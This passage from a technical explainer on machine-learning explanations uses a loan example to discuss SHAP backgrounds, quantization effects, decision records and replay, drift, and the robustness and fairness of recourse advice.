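|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 30 | 8 | 7 | +5 | −2 |
| Approved applicants | 60 | 12 | 18 | −10 | +2 |
| Approved applicants at another branch | 46 | 7 | 16 | −3 | −3 |
| Three counterfactuals | 42 | 9 | 12 | −1 | −1 |

The mean score and the two attributions add up to 10 in every row, so comparing their total with the stored score cannot reveal a change of background. A label such as "approved applicants" is not enough either, because debt counts in the applicant's favour in one of those two groups and against them in the other.

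Albini and colleagues argue that the choice of background should depend on the question. Using the whole training set shows how someone differs from a typical applicant, which may help a developer. Using only approved applicants may include homeowners with long credit histories, who are a poor comparison for a customer with a new account and no mortgage. For someone who wants to reverse a refusal, Albini and colleagues use that person's counterfactuals as the background.

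The last row of the table uses the three counterfactuals for this applicant: an income of 44, a debt of 8, or an income of 42 with a debt of 9. Their mean score is 12, so the attributions of −1 and −1 account for exactly the 2 points that the applicant lacks. Albini and colleagues add an arrow to each feature, pointing from the applicant's value towards the background mean. In this case, the arrows point towards higher income and lower debt. With the first group of approved applicants, the debt arrow would point towards more debt, which lowers the score.

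In tests on three public datasets, using models made of many decision trees, explanations that used counterfactuals as the background did better than those using other backgrounds at suggesting changes that reversed a decision. The researchers designed the measure themselves to reward this, so the result does not show that counterfactuals are the best background for other questions. A counterfactual background also differs for each applicant, so the lender has to store it with each decision.

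If a program draws the background at random, the lender needs to store the exact rows, because the ranking of features can change between draws even when the background is large. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Background Data Size*, found such changes for a small neural network that predicted deaths among intensive-care patients. A score that equals 1 for identical rankings averaged 0.43 with backgrounds of 100 rows and 0.64 with 1,000. A looser measure, based on whether variables stay in the same quarter of the ranking, gave 0.87 and 0.92.

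Saving the random seed instead of the sampled rows works only if the source table stays the same. If someone adds or deletes an applicant, the same seed can select different applicants.

### A compressed copy of the model

Developers often quantize a model before deploying it, so that it uses less memory and runs faster. The simplest method rounds each weight to the nearest of a few evenly spaced values. For *b* bits, the spacing *s* and the rounded weight are

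$$s = \frac{\max |w|}{2^{b-1}-1}, \qquad \hat{w} = s \times \text{round}(w/s)$$

The largest weight in the loan model has size 1. With 4 bits, the possible weights are 1/7 apart, so the weight of 0.5 on income becomes 4/7, or about 0.571. The refused applicant then scores 22.9 − 10 = 12.9 and gets the loan. An explainer that used the full-precision model would explain a refusal to an applicant who had been approved. With 8 bits, the weight becomes 64/127, or about 0.504, and the score of 10.2 still leads to a refusal. A model with two weights exaggerates the problem, because rounding errors partly cancel in a large network.

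A compressed model can also give the same answers for different reasons. In *Attribution Preservation in Network Compression for Reliable Network Interpretation*, Park, Yang and colleagues (2020) found this with two other forms of compression, removing weights and training a small network to imitate a large one. They compared Grad-CAM maps with outlines of the objects in photographs, counting only images that each network classified correctly. The strongest point of the map lay inside the object 80.2% of the time for the original network and 67.3% of the time for a copy about one fiftieth of the size.

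Park and colleagues then trained the small network with an extra penalty:

$$\beta \left\| \frac{M_s}{\|M_s\|} - \frac{M_t}{\|M_t\|} \right\|$$

*M_t* and *M_s* are the maps from the original and the small network, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Each map is divided by its overall size so that the penalty compares only their patterns. With the best version of this penalty, the strongest point lay inside the object 79.1% of the time, and the small network's predictions also improved. But a map inside the right outline may still be unfaithful, because the network may be using the background. Training the two maps to match could even hide differences between the networks' computations. Park and colleagues warn that their method could give people a false sense of security.

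Their experiments did not include quantization. In *Same Predictions, Different Reasons*, Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman (2026) tested it on five image networks. They trained each network to distinguish pizza from steak and, in a separate task, bikes from bicycles. They then stored the weights at 8 or 4 bits and compared the resulting Grad-CAM and LIME maps with those of the full-precision network. The table shows the average correlation between the maps, where 1 means the same pattern.

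| Network | Grad-CAM, 8 bits | Grad-CAM, 4 bits | LIME, 8 bits | LIME, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| VGG19 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| ResNet18 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.11 |

For EfficientNet-B0, the fifth of the image that LIME ranked most important after quantization overlapped with the fifth it ranked most important before quantization only slightly more than two random regions would. The overlap (the shared area divided by the total area the two regions cover) was 0.14 at 8 bits and 0.13 at 4 bits. Two randomly placed regions of this size would share 4% of the image and together cover 36%, an overlap of 0.11.

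Part of this difference may come from LIME itself. Rabbi and colleagues did not report how much LIME's maps change when it is run twice on the same network, so quantization may not be the only cause of the low correlations. The very high figures for DenseNet161 show that LIME can be stable in this setup, but it may be less stable on other networks. For MobileNetV2, LIME's maps did poorly in a fidelity test even at full precision, so a change in them is hard to interpret.

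Grad-CAM does not use random sampling, so its drop to 0.67 for EfficientNet-B0 is probably better evidence. Rabbi and colleagues also cite a 2024 study that found the same architecture highly sensitive to a different form of quantization. They describe the loss of accuracy as marginal but do not tabulate it. For one photograph of a bicycle, EfficientNet-B0's confidence fell from 0.92 to 0.54 after quantization to 8 bits, so comparing confidence might have revealed a change that comparing labels would miss.

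The quantized networks were not necessarily harder to explain. Rabbi and colleagues covered the regions each map marked as most important, then revealed them on a blurred copy, and recorded the network's confidence each time. A larger gap between the two results indicates a more faithful map. For EfficientNet-B0 with Grad-CAM, the gap was 0.24 at full precision, 0.31 at 8 bits and 0.29 at 4 bits. Maps made from the quantized network therefore described it about as well as the original network's maps described the original. The risk is in using the original network's map to explain the quantized network's decision.

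Maps differed most, with negative average correlations, on images that a network classified correctly only before quantization. Rabbi and colleagues conclude that these errors usually come with a shift in the evidence the network uses. This may be right, but if each map explains the class its own network chose, the comparison is between maps for different classes, such as pizza and steak, which can differ even within a single network.

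### Features inside a quantized language model

Explanations based on a language model's internal activity may be more fragile, because they depend on how the model represents information as well as on its output. To test this, Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, ran the same text through Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B before and after rounding their weights. Duan read each model's activity with the same sparse autoencoder both times, and counted a feature as surviving if its activity before and after rounding had a correlation above 0.9.

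The usual check on a quantized language model is perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts the next token (lower is better).

| Bits | Pythia: features surviving | Pythia: change in perplexity | Gemma: features surviving | Gemma: change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.3% | +1.0% | 99.1% | +2.6% |
| 7 | 86.3% | +2.3% | 81.3% | −5.6% |
| 6 | 62.4% | +14.7% | 51.3% | +4.0% |
| 5 | 38.0% | +71.2% | 27.7% | +17.7% |
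| 4 | 14.5% | +371.1% | 12.4% | +46.1% |

At 7 bits, Gemma's perplexity improved even though almost a fifth of its features did not survive. Someone who chose the precision by perplexity alone could therefore pick a version where many of the feature labels no longer apply. At 8 bits, nearly all features survived in both models.

The share of features that survive depends on the correlation cutoff. For Pythia at 6 bits, it is 80% with a cutoff of 0.8 and 44% with a cutoff of 0.95. Most of the features that failed at this precision were degraded but not lost, and for Gemma, none had a correlation below 0.5. Comparing the original Pythia with itself gave a correlation of exactly 1, so the procedure did not create the differences.

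Features with high peak activity were much more likely to survive. In Gemma at 6 bits, 92% of the quarter with the highest peaks survived, but only 5% of the quarter with the lowest. An auditor with little time could start by rechecking the features with low peaks.

These results do not show that the quantized model has lost the corresponding concepts. If the model represents a concept in a slightly different direction, an autoencoder trained on the original may detect it poorly even though later layers still use it. Duan did not change features and observe the output, which would have tested this. The experiment also used simple rounding, and more careful quantization methods may do less damage. Gemma's perplexity was unusually high in the main test, partly because the test cut the text into short blocks. A second test with longer context also showed an improvement at 7 bits, and even at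 6.

The safest approach is to explain the copy of the model that makes the decisions. LIME, SHAP estimates and counterfactuals need only its outputs, so they can run on a quantized model. Gradient methods work if only the weights have been rounded. If the hardware also rounds the activations, the output changes in steps and the derivative is zero almost everywhere. When developers can explain only the original model, they should compare explanations from both copies on a sample of cases. They should also rerun the method on the original to see how much its explanations vary between runs.

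### What to record

An explainer that runs later needs a record of everything that could have affected the decision or the explanation.

| Part | What the record should hold |
|---|---|
| Input | The exact values before and after preprocessing, with their sources and dates |
| Model | The exact version of the weights, their precision and the compression method |
| Preprocessing | The code version and fitted values, such as means and standard deviations |
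| Decision | The score, threshold, any other rules and the outcome |
| Explanation | The method, code version, settings, number of samples, random seed and exact background |
| Computing environment | The software libraries, drivers and hardware |

In *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance*, Vonderhaar, Couder and colleagues (2026) treat such records as requirements that developers can check. Provenance is where data and models came from and how people changed them. Common tracking tools save datasets, model versions and settings, but Vonderhaar and colleagues say these tools are not built to record details such as preprocessing steps or the choice of features. The researchers used another tool that links all these items in a graph.

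They tested one record by using it to rebuild a linear regression in a spreadsheet. They removed rows with missing values, standardised the input and fitted the line again, and got the same formula as the original program. This worked because fitting such a line involves no random choices, so the test doesn't show that a record would be enough to rebuild a neural network. Their records cover how developers built the model but not the input to each later decision, so they would not show that the lender had used an income of 36.

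A complete record makes it possible to rerun an explanation, but the explanation may still be unfaithful to the model or impossible for an applicant to understand. Checking these records therefore doesn't verify that a model is interpretable, although Vonderhaar and colleagues argue that it does.

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, recommends creating the record of an individual language-model run before the run starts. A record pieced together afterwards can miss the condition that changed the result. Verma also advises against version names that can later point to something else. If a record gives only the name "main version", the explainer will load whatever has that name when it runs. A hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, can show whether the file has changed, but someone must also keep the file.

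### Why a replay can still differ

Even with the same model, input and settings, a computer may get a different result when it repeats a calculation. It rounds after each step, so the order of additions matters. With rounding to three digits, adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because each 0.4 is lost to rounding. Adding the two small numbers first gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. Graphics processors split long sums into parts, and the split can depend on the hardware, the software and the other requests they are processing.

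Such errors usually matter little for an attribution, because nobody needs to know whether income gets +5 or +5.00001. But they can change a decision if a score lies almost exactly on the threshold. In a language model, a tiny difference can change which of two nearly tied tokens comes next, and all later text builds on that token.

Verma tested three models on school mathematics problems, with the models always choosing the most likely token. Switching between two programs for the same attention calculation changed the text of 39% to 55% of the models' answers. When Verma reran one of the models with the same program, fewer than 1% of the texts differed. Setting a random seed does not prevent these differences, because a seed controls random choices and always choosing the most likely token involves none.

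Different text does not always mean a different result. In another experiment, Verma turned prefix caching on and off. This technique stores and reuses the calculations for text that several requests share. Switching it changed 34% to 47% of the texts on average, but average accuracy moved by less than one percentage point. Still, between 2% and 5% of answers switched between right and wrong. If a lender's language model had a similar rate, a replay would sometimes reach the opposite decision and could not explain the original one.

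These figures apply to particular models and software versions, and Verma does not distribute the run records behind them, so others would have to repeat the experiments to check them. Even so, switching programs made a much larger difference than rerunning the same one, which is a strong reason to record which program was used.

Verma distinguishes between a record that lets someone rerun a model under the intended conditions and a larger "replay bundle", which also includes the other requests in progress, the cache contents, the random states and a copy of the software environment. The bundle gives the best chance of an exact replay but doesn't guarantee one. Making replay exact can also slow the system down. One of the replay controls Verma lists reduced output per second by 38% in one benchmark.

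The lender should decide in advance how much a replay may differ from the original decision, since most explanations do not need an exact replay. It might require the same decision, a score within 0.01 and attributions within 0.1. For a language model, it should also save the text the model wrote at the time, since a later run may not reproduce it.

### Keeping people's data

A record complete enough to explain a decision contains the applicant's income, debts and everything else the model used. Keeping it for years leaves more data for thieves to steal or employees to misuse. The background data may also include information about other applicants, who have no part in the dispute.

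Replacing the input with a hash would not solve this. Someone who already has a value can check it against a hash, but an explainer cannot calculate an income from one. The hash may not protect the applicant either. If incomes run from 0 to 200 thousand and debts from 0 to 100 thousand, both in whole thousands, there are only about 20,000 combinations, and someone who knew how the lender computed the hash could try all of them in moments.

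For the linear loan model, the lender can keep the two background means instead of the other applicants' records and still reproduce every attribution. For a more complex model, it needs the individual records, because the model's average output usually differs from its output for an average applicant. Synthetic records could replace real ones, but some might have impossible combinations of features. The lender can restrict access to the applicant's own record and delete it once the period for appeals has ended.

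### Explaining at the moment of decision

Computing the explanation together with the decision avoids much of this reconstruction. It makes most sense if the lender overwrites its stored inputs, cannot keep the exact model, or uses a system that may give a different result when rerun. It also suits decisions that the lender must give reasons for anyway, such as refusals. For approvals that nobody is likely to question, the lender may only need to keep a record and compute an explanation if someone asks.

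Running the model and the explainer at the same time does not guarantee that the explanation matches the decision. An explainer that looks up the applicant's income separately may get 40 a second after the model used 36. The system should pass the explainer the values that the model received, along with the model version and threshold. The explainer should then check that it gets the same score before anyone sees the explanation.

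A saved explanation also covers only the question the lender chose at the time. An applicant who receives +5 for income and −2 for debt may later ask how they compare with people who got a loan. The lender can answer this only if it still has the input and the model. If it deletes both right after saving the explanation, it protects the applicant's privacy, but nobody can check whether the explanation was right.

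## Explanations after the model or the data changes

A saved explanation can describe a past decision correctly and still be wrong about the next one. The refused applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 10 received attributions of +5 for income and −2 for debt, and was told that an income of 44 would have been enough. Suppose the lender retrains its model on newer loans and the weight on income falls from 0.5 to 0.45. The old attributions still describe the refusal, because the old model made it, and anyone can check them if the lender has kept its version records. But the new model gives the same applicant a score of 18 − 10 = 8, with +4.5 for income, and would still refuse them with an income of 44.

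The data can also change while the model stays the same. If the average income among applicants rises from 30 to 34, the SHAP value for this applicant's income falls from +5 to +3, although the applicant's score and counterfactuals do not change.

After retraining its model, a lender needs new explanations for new decisions. It should keep the original explanations for earlier decisions, because explaining last year's refusal with the new model would be a state mismatch.

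### Old explanations in fraud detection

Data drift is a change in the inputs, for example when loan applicants earn more on average. Concept drift is a change in how inputs relate to outcomes, for example when people with the same income start to repay less often. Concept drift is a good reason for a model and its explanations to change. Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, asked whether explanations lose fidelity under data drift alone.

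The data were card transactions in chronological order, some of them fraudulent. The earliest 60% were the training set, and the rest formed four windows of 59,054 transactions each. In each window, between 54% and 70% of the 376 features had a significantly different distribution than in the training period. These differences could be small, because with samples this large, a gap of less than one percentage point between two cumulative distributions is significant. The largest gap for any feature was between 16 and 23 points, depending on the window.

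To look for concept drift, Ozechi trained a classifier to tell whether a transaction came from the training period or a later window, with and without the fraud label as an input. If fraud had come to look different, adding the label should have raised accuracy, but accuracy was about 68% to 70% either way. A fraud classifier trained on the early data also did not get significantly worse on later windows. These results make large concept drift unlikely but don't rule it out. Only 3% to 4% of the transactions were fraudulent, so even a marked change in fraud would affect few cases in the first test.

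The model was an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the data at random and rates a transaction as unusual if a few splits separate it from the rest. The explanation method, ExIFFI, credits the feature used at each split. The credit is the number of training examples before the split divided by the number that remain with the transaction afterwards. A split that leaves 4 of 256 examples gives a credit of 64, and one that leaves 128 gives a credit of 2.

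Ozechi measured fidelity with a removal test, replacing the five top-ranked features with their medians from the training period:

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{|s(x') - s(x)|}{|s(x)|}$$

Here *s(x)* is the original score and *s(x′)* is the score after the replacement. Replacing the top-ranked feature changed the score about 24 times as much as replacing a random one, so the rankings reflect something the forest uses.

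A forest that Ozechi trained once and never updated had a fidelity of 0.0349 in the first window and 0.0317 in the last, a fall of 9%. Ozechi concludes that drift makes explanations less faithful, but a forest trained on the last window also had lower fidelity there (0.0289) than in the first window (0.0306), which the model's age cannot explain. Perhaps the scores of later transactions depend less on any five features, in which case even a perfectly correct explanation would do worse on this measure. The top five features' share of the total importance did fall, from 18% to 17%, which is consistent with this.

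The comparison between old and new explanations is more informative. Ozechi retrained the forest on all data up to the end of each window, then replaced either the five features listed in the new forest's explanation or the five listed in the original forest's.

| Window | Fresh explanation | Old explanation | Old relative to fresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.036 | 0.027 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.041 | 0.029 | 0.72 |
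| 3 | 0.039 | 0.030 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 0.041 | 0.029 | 0.72 |

Five random features gave about 0.002, so the old explanations were still far better than chance. They were roughly a quarter less faithful to the new model than fresh ones, and this gap did not grow over the four windows. Ozechi describes the gap as a fixed loss of faithfulness from using an older explanation, and recommends computing new explanations after every update when people need an accurate account of current decisions. Old explanations can still serve as a rough diagnostic.

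The gap was already present after the first update, which added only a sixth to the training data. Much of it may therefore come from retraining itself. An isolation forest splits at random, and Hwang and colleagues found with other models that a new random seed alone can change an explanation. The experiment did not include a second forest trained on the original data, which would have shown how much of the gap is due to drift. One author ran the experiment with one dataset, one type of detector and one explanation method, so the figure of a quarter may not apply to SHAP values for a credit model.

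Ozechi also argues that monitoring a detector's accuracy will not reveal a loss of fidelity. That may be true in general, but in this case accuracy and fidelity fell together. The fixed forest's F1 score, which combines the share of alerts that are correct with the share of fraud caught, fell from 0.27 to 0.20, a large enough drop to alert a team monitoring only that score.

### Advice that stops working

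An outdated explanation can waste months of an applicant's effort if they act on it, while for a fraud analyst it is a slightly worse clue. The refused applicant raises their income to 44, as advised, and applies again. The retrained model gives a score of 0.45 × 44 − 10 = 9.8, and the lender refuses again. The applicant would now need an income of about 49.

In *A Series of Unfortunate Counterfactual Events*, Ferrario and Loi (2020) describe how a retrained model can still reject a person who has done what a counterfactual recommended. They point out that counterfactuals are usually generated on the assumption that the model will stay the same, while most deployed models are retrained from time to time.

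How often this happens varies greatly. *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild* (Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju, 2020) measured it by training a model on one dataset and generating recourse for everyone who received an unfavourable prediction. The researchers then trained the same type of model on a changed dataset and counted how much of the old advice no longer worked. One comparison used bail decisions from 1978 and 1980. They tested the method by Wachter and colleagues, which looks for the nearest input with a favourable outcome, and "actionable recourse", which considers only feature values already present in the data.

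| Model | Accuracy, 1978 and 1980 | Advice invalidated, nearest input | Advice invalidated, actionable recourse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 94%, 95% | 98% | 97% |
| Linear support vector machine | 81%, 79% | 100% | 3% |
| Small neural network | 99%, 99% | 91% | 19% |
| Larger neural network | 99%, 100% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Boosted trees | 100%, 100% | 0.5% | 0% |

Model accuracy did not predict whether advice would become invalid, and no method was reliable across datasets. After coding errors in the German credit data were corrected, the retrained support vector machine rejected all the advice from actionable recourse but none from the other method. With a random forest, 96% of the recourse based on a causal model of the applicants' features failed. Because the rates vary so much, a lender can't rely on an average and has to measure the rate for its own model, which it can do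 by running old advice through each new version before deployment.

### Cheap advice and safe advice

Most recourse methods look for the smallest change that would reverse a decision, so their advice tends to take an applicant just past the threshold, where a small change in the model can reverse the decision again. Suppose only the lender's threshold moves, by a normally distributed amount with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 point.

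| Advised income | Margin above the old threshold | Chance of a second refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 44 | 0 points | 50% |
| 46 | 1 point | 16% |
| 48 | 2 points | 2% |

The first additional 2 thousand of income cuts the risk by 34 percentage points, and the next 2 thousand by only 14.

Rawal and colleagues prove a general version of this trade-off. Of two pieces of advice for the same person, the one that takes less effort to follow has at least as high an expected chance of being invalidated as the other. They assume that the boundary between refusal and approval moves by zero on average and that the distance from the person to the boundary follows the same distribution for both pieces of advice. Under these assumptions, advice that takes more effort moves the person further past the boundary on average.

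The second assumption can fail. In the loan model, reducing debt by 2 is a smaller change than raising income by 4, and either one brings an applicant exactly to the threshold. After retraining, the applicant who reduced their debt scores 18 − 8 = 10 and the one who raised their income scores 9.8. The smaller change came slightly closer to approval because the weight on debt did not change. An applicant choosing between two options can't tell from the size of the changes alone which one is safer.

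For a linear model whose boundary moves against applicants by a distance δ, Rawal and colleagues calculate the share of advice that fails as

$$1 - e^{-\rho\delta}$$

where 1/ρ is the average distance by which the advice overshoots the old boundary. If it overshoots by 2 points on average and the threshold rises by 1, then 39% of it fails. The formula assumes that the search for a counterfactual has the same chance of stopping at each step. A search that always finds the exact minimum doesn't overshoot at all, so any rise in the threshold invalidates all of its advice.

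### Planning for the worst plausible model

A lender could add a margin by guesswork, but Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, derive it from the changes they expect in the model. Their method, ROAR, looks for the input *x″* that solves

$$\min_{x''} \; \max_{\delta \in \Delta} \; \ell\bigl(M_\delta(x''),\,1\bigr) + \lambda\, c(x, x'')$$

Δ is the set of model changes to guard against, and *M_δ* is the model after one such change. The loss ℓ is large when that model is far from approving *x″*, *c* is the cost of getting from the applicant's current input *x* to *x″*, and λ sets the weight given to cost. The program finds the model change that would do the most harm to the current advice, adjusts the advice to withstand it, and repeats both steps until the result converges.

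In the loan model, suppose each weight may move by up to 0.05. The worst case for the applicant is a weight of 0.45 on income and −1.05 on debt. With a debt of 10, approval then requires

0.45 × income − 10.5 ≥ 12

which gives an income of 50. An applicant who reached 50 would get the loan from the retrained model. But if the weight on income had fallen to 0.4, the score would be 20 − 10 = 10, and even this advice would fail.

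Upadhyay and colleagues tested ROAR on corrected credit data, small-business loans from different years, and student data from two schools. The table gives results for logistic regression, where cost is the total change in the features after scaling.

| Data change | Nearest input: cost, still valid | Actionable recourse: cost, still valid | ROAR: cost, still valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected credit data | 1.02, 54% | 0.85, 53% | 3.13, 94% |
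| Business loans over time | 3.57, 31% | 1.50, 16% | 3.14, 98% |
| Different school | 8.37, 29% | 5.29, 43% | 10.88, 67% |

ROAR's advice was much more likely to stay valid, but it usually required larger changes. On the credit data, the changes were about three times as large as those required by the alternatives. On the business loans, however, ROAR's advice required slightly smaller changes than the nearest-input method's and was three times as likely to stay valid. The nearest-input method evidently did not always find the smallest change that would work, so some of ROAR's improvement may come from a better search.

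For a neural network, ROAR uses a linear approximation from LIME, so errors in the approximation affect its advice. On the credit data, 22% of its advice failed even on the original network. Upadhyay and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how much more change ROAR's advice can require, but the limit is too loose to reassure an applicant. At 95% confidence, one term of the limit alone is 1.22 times the greatest distance between any two possible inputs.

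### When the applicant's situation changes

Advice can also become wrong without any change to the model. Suppose the lender adjusts incomes for inflation, and the applicant's pay loses 1 thousand a year in real terms. If they take two years to earn the additional 4 thousand advised, their income is 40 − 2 + 4 = 42, and the unchanged model gives a score of 11. Adding a margin to the advice only postpones the problem. An additional 8 thousand would be enough after four years, but not after five.

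*Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (De Toni, Teso and colleagues, 2024) proves that this holds generally: for advice with any fixed safety tolerance, some trend and some delay will make the advice fail. The proof does not show that such trends are common. The paper examines methods that guard against errors in the applicant's data while the model stays fixed. It does not test ROAR, which guards against changes in the model, and it treats the two kinds of protection as complementary. But ROAR allows for changes in the model's weights, not in the applicant's income, so it offers no specific protection against this trend either.

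Computing new advice when the person reapplies does not solve the problem, because the new advice also takes time to carry out. De Toni and colleagues forecast the applicant's features at a chosen future date, sample many possible outcomes, and look for a change that would work even in the worst of them. They compared this method with three existing ones on simulated loan applicants whose incomes followed a trend. The table shows how much of the advice worked at two points in the simulation, with the existing methods set to the larger of two safety tolerances.

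| Method | Step 50 | Step 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Each feature changed independently | 91% | 17% |
| Causal, for the individual | 92% | 24% |
| Causal, for similar people | 78% | 39% |
| Causal, with a forecast | 82% | 72% |

The forecast helped a great deal, but its result at step 100 varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 41 percentage points. In a simulation based on criminal-justice data, the forecast underestimated the trend, and by step 100 one existing method did better (87% against 78%). In another simulation, based on census incomes, the same method kept 97% of its advice valid without a forecast. The researchers added the trends themselves, so these experiments show how a trend can affect advice but not how many real applicants face one. Banks have records of people who reapplied but rarely share them.

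Other applicants can also raise the score needed for a loan. Suppose the lender can fund only two loans a month, and this month's applicants score 15, 12, 10 and 9. The two who are refused are told they need a 12, and both return next month with that score. But two new applicants score 14 and 13 and take both loans, so the returning applicants are refused again, even though they followed the advice and the model has not changed. In *Setting the Right Expectations*, Fonseca, Bell and colleagues (2023) simulated such competition over many rounds, varying how many new applicants arrived and how people acted on their advice. Recourse was reliable over time only under a small set of conditions. Their results depend on assumptions about behaviour, but the mechanism applies wherever places are limited, as in hiring or university admissions.

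### Who pays for keeping advice valid

Every remedy assigns the risk of change to somebody. For the refused applicant, the main options look like this:

| Remedy | What the lender tells the applicant | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Safety margin | Reach an income of 50 | The applicant, who must earn 6 more than the old model required |
| Expiry date | Reach 44 by the end of March | Applicants who need longer |
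| Promise | Reach 44 by the end of March and get the loan | The lender, if more of these borrowers default |
| Choice among models | Reach 44, and the lender will try to keep this valid | The lender, and applicants whom another model would have approved |

Unlike the other remedies, a safety margin also helps with other lenders, who are more likely to approve an applicant who reaches 50. But everyone who follows the advice has to make a larger change, including those who would have got the loan without the margin. A larger change also takes longer, so the model is more likely to change again in the meantime.

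Robust advice may also burden some groups more than others. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026) argue in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* that advice is most robust in regions of the training data where favourable outcomes clearly outnumber unfavourable ones, and that these regions mostly reflect the majority. In hiring, for example, robust advice might steer a self-taught applicant towards a formal degree. Across 36 datasets, settings whose advice survived retraining more often usually had larger gaps in "social burden" between groups. A group's social burden is the share of its members who are refused multiplied by the average effort needed to follow the advice they receive.

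Part of this result follows from how the researchers measured the gap, which is the difference between two groups' burdens. A group's burden is its refusal rate multiplied by its average cost. If one group has a refusal rate of 40% and an average cost of 3, and another has a rate of 20% and a cost of 2, their burdens are 1.2 and 0.4, so the gap is 0.8. Doubling everyone's cost doubles the gap to 1.6, although the first group's burden is still three times the second's. The additional hardship is real, but the correlation alone doesn't show that robust methods treat minorities proportionally worse.

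An expiry date places almost no burden on the lender and at least warns the applicant that the advice is temporary. But it favours people who can change their circumstances quickly. As Ferrario and Loi note, raising yearly income by $10,000 may be fairly easy for an affluent person and daunting for someone on a low income. Without a promise from the lender, the date also guarantees nothing, because the lender could retrain the model the following week.

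Wachter and colleagues suggested that organisations could commit by contract to granting the preferred outcome to anyone who meets a counterfactual's terms within a specified period. A lender that does so bears the risk of its model changing, which seems fair because it decides when to retrain. Its losses depend on why the model changed. If the lender earns 500 on each repaid loan and loses 4,000 on each default, it still makes an average of 50 per loan when 10% of the returning applicants default. If the model changed because repayment has worsened, and 15% default, it loses an average of 175 per loan. The loan also leaves borrowers who default worse off.

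A lender that promises a loan to applicants who meet a counterfactual's conditions must define those conditions precisely. If the applicant's income rises to 44 but their debt also rises to 15, they have not met the conditions. The lender also has to decide whether to adjust the 44 for inflation, and it cannot promise more loans than it can fund. Ferrario and Loi observe that nobody had worked out how such contracts would operate when hundreds of customers ask for counterfactuals. A cautious lender might protect itself by quoting 50 instead of 44, which would shift the burden back to the applicant by requiring a higher income.

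Ferrario and Loi propose using the counterfactuals already given out when retraining the model. According to Fonseca and colleagues, they add these counterfactuals to the training data. The new model is then more likely to approve people who followed the advice, but it also learns from outcomes that nobody has observed, because the lender does not yet know whether an applicant with an income of 44 would repay.

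Ganesh and colleagues would have the lender train several equally accurate models and deploy the one that keeps the most past advice valid. If a randomly chosen model would approve a particular applicant with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* such models does is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

Ten models raise the chance from 50% to 99.9% when *p* = 0.5, but only from 2% to 18% when *p* = 0.02. The researchers see this as an advantage, because the people who benefit most are borderline cases rather than those whom nearly every good model would refuse.

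The formula covers one applicant, but the lender has to use the same model for everyone. Suppose twenty people have followed their advice, each has a 50% chance of approval under any given model, and their results are independent. The best of ten models would then approve about 13 of them, compared with 10 for a random model. The benefit is larger if their results are positively correlated. In the experiments, choosing among 10 or 100 models kept more of the advice valid, mainly where about half of it would have stayed valid anyway. It did not increase the gaps between groups.

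These experiments split each dataset at random into an earlier and a later half, so both came from the same population. They show that choosing a model helps when retraining changes decisions by chance. But if income has become a weaker sign of repayment, there may be no accurate model that still approves an applicant with an income of 44 and a debt of 10. Choosing a model that favours returning applicants can also mean refusing new ones whom another equally accurate model would have approved.

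A promise with an expiry date would work well with a choice among models, because the choice reduces the number of promises that the lender has to honour against its own model's prediction. A lender that makes no promise should word its letters as statements about the past decision, not as predictions. "An income of 44 would have been enough in March" stays true if the lender changes its model, while "Raise your income to 44 and you will get the loan" may become false.

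## Choosing the level of detail

A lender that writes "An income of 44 would have been enough in March" gives the applicant a true and useful fact in one sentence. The sentence leaves out the debt, the threshold, the weights and every other change that would have led to approval. A longer letter could include all of these, but the applicant might then overlook the income figure, which they can act on.

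### The dials of detail

The easiest thing to adjust is the number of factors an explanation lists. A lender can also choose how specific to be, writing either "your May and June payments arrived late" or just "payment history". An explanation can cover one decision or the whole model. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) calls these local and global explanations. An explanation can also give a result with or without its uncertainty.

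Each of these choices can change the meaning of an explanation as well as its length. Suppose a lender with a larger model refuses an applicant whose score is 5 points below the average, and SHAP divides the gap among six features.

| Feature | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Late payments | −6 |
| Income | +5 |
| Less than a year in current job | −1 |
| Recent change of address | −1 |
| New bank account | −1 |
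| New phone contract | −1 |

If the letter shows only the two largest contributions, −6 and +5, it covers 11 of the 15 points of total size (ignoring the signs), or 73%. But these two sum to −1, so the reader sees a nearly balanced case. The four missing features are small, but they all count against the applicant and together take off another 4 points.

In general, if *T* is the total size of all contributions and the features shown, *K*, make up a share *C* of it, the missing ones can add up to anything within

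$$\Bigl|\sum_{i \notin K}\phi_i\Bigr| \le (1-C)\,T$$

Here the omitted features can shift the total by at most 4 points either way. A reader who knows only the two contributions and the 73% can work out that the total lies between −5 and +3, but not whether the applicant is above or below average. The sum of the two contributions can also have the opposite sign from the total. If late payments counted −5 and income +6, the two would still cover 73% and would sum to +1, while all six features would sum to −3.

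Adding the line "four other factors: −4" makes the numbers add up again. This works less well when the remaining contributions cancel out. If they were +4, +4, −4 and −4, the line would read "four other factors: 0", as if none of them had mattered. The lender could instead write "other factors: +8 and −8".

Grouping features under broader terms can also recover reasons that a short list leaves out. The four small features all describe a short track record, and grouped under that name they add up to −4, enough for a place in a list of three. But if a lender merges late payments and income into "finances", the total for the pair is −1, which hides the largest reason for the refusal. The lender's choice of groups therefore partly determines which reason comes first.

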